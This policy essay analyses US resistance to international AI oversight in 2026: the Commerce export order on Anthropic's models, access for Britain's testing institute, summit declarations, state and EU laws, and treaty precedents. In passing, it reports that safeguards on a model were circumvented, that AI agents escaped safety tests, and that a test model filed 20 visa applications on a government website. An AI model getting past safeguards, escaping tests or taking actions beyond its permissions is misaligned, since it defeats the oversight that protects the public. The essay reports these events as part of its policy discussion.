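Security researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way around the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign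 employees.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not screen out foreign users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

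On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Rasser's figure of 18 days is right for Fable, but some American users of Mythos were without it for about two weeks.

**How dangerous the flaw was.** The public record does not show whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government never published its evidence. An official told Axios that another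 company had got past the safeguards on Mythos, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, whereas Anthropic discussed Fable, which runs on the same underlying system.

Some people suspected the government issued the order as revenge, since Anthropic and the Pentagon had been fighting for months and one senior defence official had publicly called Dario Amodei a liar. Rasser thought an observer could reasonably see personal animosity in the order, though he did not base his argument on it. But two weeks later, OpenAI said it had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company. They may also have wanted to look even-handed by then.

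**The legal basis for the controls was disputed.** Officials relied on a 2018 export control law. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could cite. The government lifted the controls a week later.

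In return for the government lifting the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future ones, and report malicious activity, The Express Tribune reported. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

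So Washington does not oppose control of AI. With one letter, it in effect took a product away from people worldwide and kept the power to do so again. In September, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

The American export order is consistent with what Kratsios has always said, that nations should govern AI for themselves, even if foreigners feel its effects most. It is harder to reconcile with his other arguments. The administration warns against speculative risks, but it acted on a disputed finding within about a day. It complains about unaccountable bureaucrats, yet nobody outside the government could see the evidence or appeal to an independent reviewer. Foreign customers had no say, and no international agency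 yet proposed could have acted so quickly with so little explanation.

The episode also counts against the claim that national agencies are enough. US and British government testers had spent weeks examining Fable's safeguards before its release, but officials had no agreed way to weigh a new finding against those results. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with defined emergency powers and protection from industry influence, and wants the US and its allies to eventually recognise each other's reviews. This would satisfy most of Kratsios's concerns about accountability. It would also be a small step towards international oversight while leaving American courts in charge.

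### Company money, the American lead and the retreat from the UN

The official reasons may not be the real ones. Critics first point to company influence, and the sums are large enough to make that explanation plausible. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, was pleased with the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill. In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), its policy chief commended Lutnick and Kratsios for building consensus.

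But the companies disagree with one another. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang thought the fears were overblown, according to Roytburg. The heads of the two leading American developers then asked the Security Council for international action, and the administration turned them down. If companies are steering American policy, investors, chipmakers and Meta must be doing so more than Anthropic. The June order began when a chief executive spoke to a cabinet secretary, so access clearly matters, but this doesn't show that access decided American policy on the UN.

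A second explanation is that Washington wants to keep its lead, and officials are fairly open about this. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), Kratsios told Asian and Pacific ministers that America planned to stay ahead and become the world's "partner of choice". CSIS notes that the 2025 order on AI exports aims to spread American technology, standards and governance models to secure American dominance. On that reading, the United States does not object to common rules as long as they are American. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once officials treat the lead as a matter of national security, they can describe any slowdown as dangerous.

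The desire to stay ahead of China may not fully explain US resistance. A country in the lead might want an agreement that stopped both countries where they are, because it would preserve its advantage, and Amodei has pitched his plan to Washington partly on that basis. The administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence, which a government that cared only about its lead would not do.

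The withdrawals of January 2026 suggest a third explanation, that AI is just one more subject on which this administration does not want to work through international bodies. After a review of all American memberships that he had ordered in February 2025, Trump chose to leave 66 organisations, 31 of them part of the UN system and none of them mainly concerned with governing AI. Climate and equality bodies drew most of the attention, but the list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which mainly collect statistics. Trump had already announced American departures from the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture.

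Two entries on the list are hard to reconcile with the official arguments. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that opposes online censorship, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries defend themselves against cyberattacks. Neither can regulate anyone, and a government whose main worry about AI bodies was censorship or Chinese influence over technology would have had good reasons to stay in the coalition.

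Still, a general retreat from international organisations cannot fully explain US resistance. In the same period, the United States founded Pax Silica, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and remained in the network of testing institutes. It left organisations it could not steer or did not care about, and built new ones it could steer.

Finally, many officials may not believe in the danger. Trump told the General Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", and has called the threat to human survival a hoax, according to Roytburg. CSIS also attributes the American position partly to scepticism about large-scale risks. Disbelief explains the speeches better than anything else does, but it fits the June order only if officials take hacking seriously and dismiss loss of control, which is quite possible.

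These explanations lead to different predictions, so later events could separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence against it so far | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that rivals will cheat undetected | Votes against bodies with nothing to verify | Washington funds verification research, or accepts limits once inspectors can check them |
| Company influence | Refusal of what OpenAI and Anthropic requested | Policy changes soon after Nvidia, Meta or major investors change their minds |
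| Keeping the lead | Chip sales to China; no interest in a freeze | Washington accepts limits only where China would have to stop further behind |
| Retreat from international bodies | Pax Silica, New Delhi, the testing network | Refusals in AI follow refusals in health, trade and other fields |
| Disbelief in severe risks | The June order; the incident channel with China | A serious accident changes the policy though nothing else has changed |

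The July attack on Hugging Face partly tested whether the US government resists oversight because it doubts the risks of AI. Two months later Trump still rejected international control, but his government agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Internal documents would be better evidence. For example, the case that security concerns were real would be stronger if the Commerce Department's files from June contained a technical assessment of Fable, and weaker if they contained only Jassy's warning and complaints about Anthropic. More than one explanation could be right, since Bessent, Kratsios and Lutnick may have different motives.

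### Disagreement at home

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's speeches suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 per cent were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent were more concerned that it would go too far. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including clear majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, and 9 per cent chose speed.

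The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its result deserves more caution than Pew's or Gallup's. People also tend to favour safety in surveys, where they don't have to give anything up for it. More importantly, these questions were about rules in general, not about who should make them, so someone who wants strict American rules may still dislike the idea of UN inspectors.

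Congress has resisted the president on domestic rules, though it has not passed a general AI law. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, as Common Dreams recalled, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposed ban. That September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. On 10 August 2026 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from safety tests, as Xiao recounts. Days earlier Trump had complained that Congress was trying to regulate the industry out of business.

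*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. But those allies include the Lexington Institute, which welcomed Kratsios's message that the UN would not dictate American policy, and Leading the Future, which has more money than its opponents. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI rules, a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025.

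Some of the president's sharpest critics on AI are conservatives. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hawley argues that AI companies threaten workers and children. But Bannon has spent much of his career attacking global institutions, and Hawley's bill gives power to an American department. They might help pass a national licensing law, but they are much less likely to supply Republican votes for a treaty, which would need two-thirds of the Senate.

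## What American refusal does to international coordination

No treaty gives other governments a right to examine American models, so their access depends on the goodwill of the developers and Washington. Britain lost some of that goodwill for several weeks in the autumn of 2026, the clearest harm so far from the American position. Summit texts have also grown weaker and rival forums have multiplied, but American policy is only one of the causes.

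### Access to models and incident reports

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models before release, by voluntary arrangement. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026, the institute had not received it, although similar American organisations had, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Politico reported a likely reason on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. An official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

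The official also said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is sensible, since these models can find software flaws and defenders benefit from a head start. But British testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, and any weakness they miss endangers Americans too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The two governments could have tested Mythos 5.1 side by side, as they did with Fable 5 in the spring.

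By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The restriction was also uneven, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same month, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out. That is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model. Britain bears some responsibility too. It has no law requiring developers to hand over a model, so the institute had no legal power to insist when Washington asked them not to.

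Washington also influences which foreign organisations may use the strongest models. In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval to add partners to their restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A month earlier the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

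However, the Commission already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An updated version scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. In June, while export controls barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, OpenAI was expanding its partnerships in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The administration was therefore not consistently denying allies this kind of capability, but they could not predict which models they would get. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

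Information about accidents mostly stays in the United States as well. In October the White House's AI task force said companies must report and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the task force had not specified any penalties. The reports go to the American government, which has not announced any general duty to pass them on. Apart from the new channel with China, a foreign government would depend on the company or Washington choosing to warn it.

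American auditors may eventually produce some of the evidence that other countries lack. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Other countries would benefit if the companies published the audit results.

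The UN has lost less than Britain because its Scientific Panel never had any right of access to models or company records. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in September that a handful of companies were bypassing the Panel, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). American opposition makes the companies less likely to stop bypassing the Panel, but it did not cause the Panel's lack of access.

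### Softer texts

The table compares four texts published by the UK Government, the Prime Minister of Canada, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) and the G20.

| Text | Severe risks named | Testing | Institutions | US endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Cyber, biotechnology and loss of control; possible "catastrophic" harm | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to build tools for it | A research network and more summits | Yes |
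| Paris, February 2025 | None; mentions risks to reliable information | No new commitment | UN Panel and Dialogue; a public-interest AI platform | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; refers to "potential security aspects" | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | Voluntary platforms | Yes |
| Chapel Hill, September 2026 | None | Trials to bring products to market; better measurement of AI | None; national sovereignty over governance | Yes, as host |

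As the summit texts became softer, more countries endorsed them: 28 at Bletchley, 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, while the Bletchley Declaration, which was no more binding, never uses it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support showed the New Delhi agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026)). Brookings saw the US endorsement as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation.

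It is hard to show that the United States caused the softening. France had moved its summit away from safety before JD Vance arrived, and the United States still refused the resulting text. A revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, circulated to European governments nine days before the declaration's date, is almost identical to the final version (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)), so any American pressure must have come earlier. India also had its own reason to avoid contentious wording, since it wanted as many signatories as possible and delayed publication by a day to collect more. TIME reported that the voluntary company commitments India announced at the summit did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on AI risks and emphasised sharing data on how people use AI.

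The texts written without the United States later in 2026 are better evidence. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal in September and the declaration signed in Paris in November both describe specific dangers and call for independent evaluation. Their signatories were willing to say more about danger when they did not need American agreement, so including the United States probably does weaken what a text says. But leaving it out also has a drawback, because the United States is not committed to anything in a text it declines to sign.

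The Carolina Principles are due to go to G20 leaders for formal adoption this month, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The published G20 text does not rule out new AI bodies, so a leader who adopts it in Miami could still support one.

### Rival forums and Chinese leadership

Governments can now discuss AI in the UN Dialogue, the network of testing institutes, Pax Silica or the group that signed the Paris Declaration. China's WAICO will be another option once enough states ratify its agreement. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica while hosting its own global summit in February. In September South Korea's president promised a global AI hub for international organisations, development banks, industry and universities, and Britain is planning the Manchester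 Compact.

A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow all of these forums. An incident discussed in one may never come up in another, and each can develop its own reporting form and tests. The United States added to this fragmentation by founding Pax Silica and campaigning against the UN Dialogue, but the problem is older than this administration. The UN's advisers had already found in 2024 that most countries were left out of the leading AI initiatives.

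Some of the duplication also gives governments a fallback. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses. Independent auditors would be valuable even if the United States changed its policy, though training them will take years.

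China benefits from American refusal because it can support UN oversight without having to accept any. As long as the United States rejects an inspectorate, China doesn't have to say which laboratories inspectors could enter or what they could see. An American offer of reciprocal inspections would be a good test of China's position, but the administration has not made one.

So far China has led mainly in training and development aid, but Chinese companies may gain more from advice that the UN Scientific Panel gave independently of Beijing. In November the Panel told governments that they did not have to rely on frontier models and could adapt openly available ones to local needs, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel did not favour any country's models, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

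### How much a partial agreement could reduce risk

An invented example shows roughly what is at stake. Suppose there are five frontier developers, three of them American, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance that all five avoid it:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

Now suppose that an international agreement halves the risk at the two developers outside the United States and changes nothing at the other three:

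1 − (0.98³ × 0.99²) ≈ 7.8 per cent

If all five halve their risk, the total falls much further:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

The partial agreement achieves about two-fifths of the possible reduction. That is worth having, but foreign governments cannot make up the rest by being stricter at home. If they shut down both of their developers, the total would still be 5.9 per cent, which is higher than if all five developers took moderate precautions.

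The model assigns every developer the same risk. If the leading developers account for most of the risk, a partial agreement reduces the total by less. If the three American developers each carry a 3 per cent risk and the other two 0.5 per cent each, the total is again 9.6 per cent, but halving the two foreign risks only lowers it to 9.2 per cent. A partial agreement would reduce the total by more if foreign developers were more careless than American ones.

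The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because developers copy one another's methods and may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a hidden flaw causes a disaster at all five developers or at none. The yearly chance of disaster is then 2 per cent. Repairing only the two foreign models does not lower it, but telling the Americans about the flaw might.

The model also leaves out how American companies might react. They might rush to exploit their rivals' caution, and if that raised each company's risk from 2 to 2.7 per cent, it would cancel the gain. They might also adopt a foreign safety method because it works or because a foreign law requires it. The example also assumes that an agreement would halve a developer's risk, but nobody knows how much testing or inspection would reduce it.

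### Agreements made without Washington

Governments have often gone ahead without the United States. How well this worked depended largely on whether the members were causing the problem themselves.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the most encouraging case. The United States refused to join after failing to win an exception for Korea, and China, India and Russia also stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The ban also seems to have influenced non-members, since American forces are known to have used such a mine only once after the 1991 Gulf War. But Joe Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European members that border Russia left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

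The comparison with landmines works better for how governments use AI, for instance in policing, than for how AI is developed. Each government controls its own use of AI, just as a country can protect its farmers by clearing its own minefields whatever other armies do. But a country that restrains its own AI developers is still exposed to models developed elsewhere.

The International Criminal Court shows how a country can put pressure on an institution it hasn't joined. In 1998, 120 states voted to create the court, and the United States was one of seven that voted against it. The court opened in 2002 and has convicted several militia leaders. But the year it opened, Congress passed a law allowing the president to use force to free Americans held by the court, and Trump imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and 2025. In September 2026, Washington was preparing what could be its most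 sweeping sanctions yet, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), which mentioned them alongside its report on the AI appeal. An AI inspectorate would be even more exposed to this kind of pressure, since it would probably need American chips, cloud services and models.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, is the closest match to the invented example. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, and the 36 countries that took full part in its first period all met their obligations, some by buying credits abroad. Yet world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, largely because of growth in China and other countries whose emissions the protocol did not limit. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, arguing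 that an agreement could not work without the two largest emitters, China and the United States, which now also lead in AI.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which Ronald Reagan's administration backed, did far better. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol controls. It could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act until most of the market had joined. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave outsiders a strong reason to join because the American and European markets were inside the agreement.

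This success had other causes besides American support. Companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, whereas frontier AI has no such substitute. American officials also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of the controls. Reagan supported the agreement partly because it was a good bargain for the United States.

The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until it was ratified by rich countries that produced at least 55 per cent of the group's emissions. A similar rule based on computing power would give Washington a veto over an AI treaty, because the United States has so much of the world's AI computing power that a threshold of 55 per cent or more could not be met without it. To avoid that veto, the drafters would have to set a lower threshold and accept that most of the world's AI chips would be outside the agreement.

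### Laws that reach American developers anyway

Foreign governments can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets without American consent. The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused to, gives more detailed instructions, such as a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

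Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not these duties on frontier developers. The Commission acts for 27 states and can check and punish developers, which makes it a regional version of the international oversight body that Washington rejects.

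The Commission's powers depend on a developer wanting to sell in Europe. The Act largely exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, and it does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A developer that offers a model only to approved American organisations has probably not placed it on the European market. The American restrictions on Mythos may therefore have kept the most dangerous models outside the strictest foreign law. Washington can also press the Commission to treat American companies leniently. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A Commission spokesman told Axios in July 2026 that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", but that does not rule out lenient enforcement.

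Developers cannot avoid American state laws so easily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, a subject most summit texts omit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

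Foreign institutes gain something from these laws because anyone can read the published frameworks. They gain less from the incident reports, which California keeps confidential apart from an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027. The penalties are also light, with New York's maximum fine for a first violation set at $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue. No state can delay a release as some proposed international bodies could.

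The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but they can cooperate with foreign governments in other ways. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued to break the link and lost in a federal district court in 2020. If California changed its confidentiality rules, it might similarly arrange to share incident data with Britain's institute. It could expect another lawsuit, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress could also override state AI laws, though the Senate refused to in 2025.

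US state and European laws thus do part of what an international body would do to regulate American developers. But they don't bind a Chinese developer that sells in neither market, and they give most countries no say in the rules.

### What refusal may prevent

A bad institution could be worse than none because it might reassure the public without reducing any danger, and governments would find it hard to replace once it had staff and a budget. Companies or their backers might also influence it. A Byline Times investigation found that the UN Scientific Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assessed, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest (Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). This gives some support to Vance's warning that established companies can shape safety policy. But these ties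 do not prove that donors changed any findings, and stricter disclosure rules would be a more obvious remedy than opposing the Panel.

Open refusal can also spare other governments from making concessions to a country that will not join. At Kyoto, American negotiators won the right for countries to trade emission allowances, but the United States then did not join. Much the same happened with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Governments that know the United States will not join can write the text they want. The September appeal and the Paris Declaration suggest that some have begun to do so.

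Small groups of countries can move faster than the whole UN. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 to agree on export rules. Their group now has 48 members. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community. Frontier AI suits this approach because a few governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. American officials could fairly argue that they should reach agreement with China and close allies first and let others join later.

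The talks with China and Pax Silica are only a start, since neither has placed any safety duties on developers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group of 1975 worked because its members agreed to restrict their own exports, and the United States has not yet offered a comparable limit on its own AI companies.

The United States could also reduce much of the danger alone. In the invented example, if the three American developers halved their risks and the two foreign ones did nothing, the total would fall from 9.6 to 6.8 per cent, a larger reduction than a foreign agreement would achieve without the American developers. Mandatory incident reports and outside auditors are a start. But the task force has announced no penalties for companies that fail to report, and its accord with the companies is not binding. A later administration could drop these measures, and foreign governments would have no agreement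 to hold it to.
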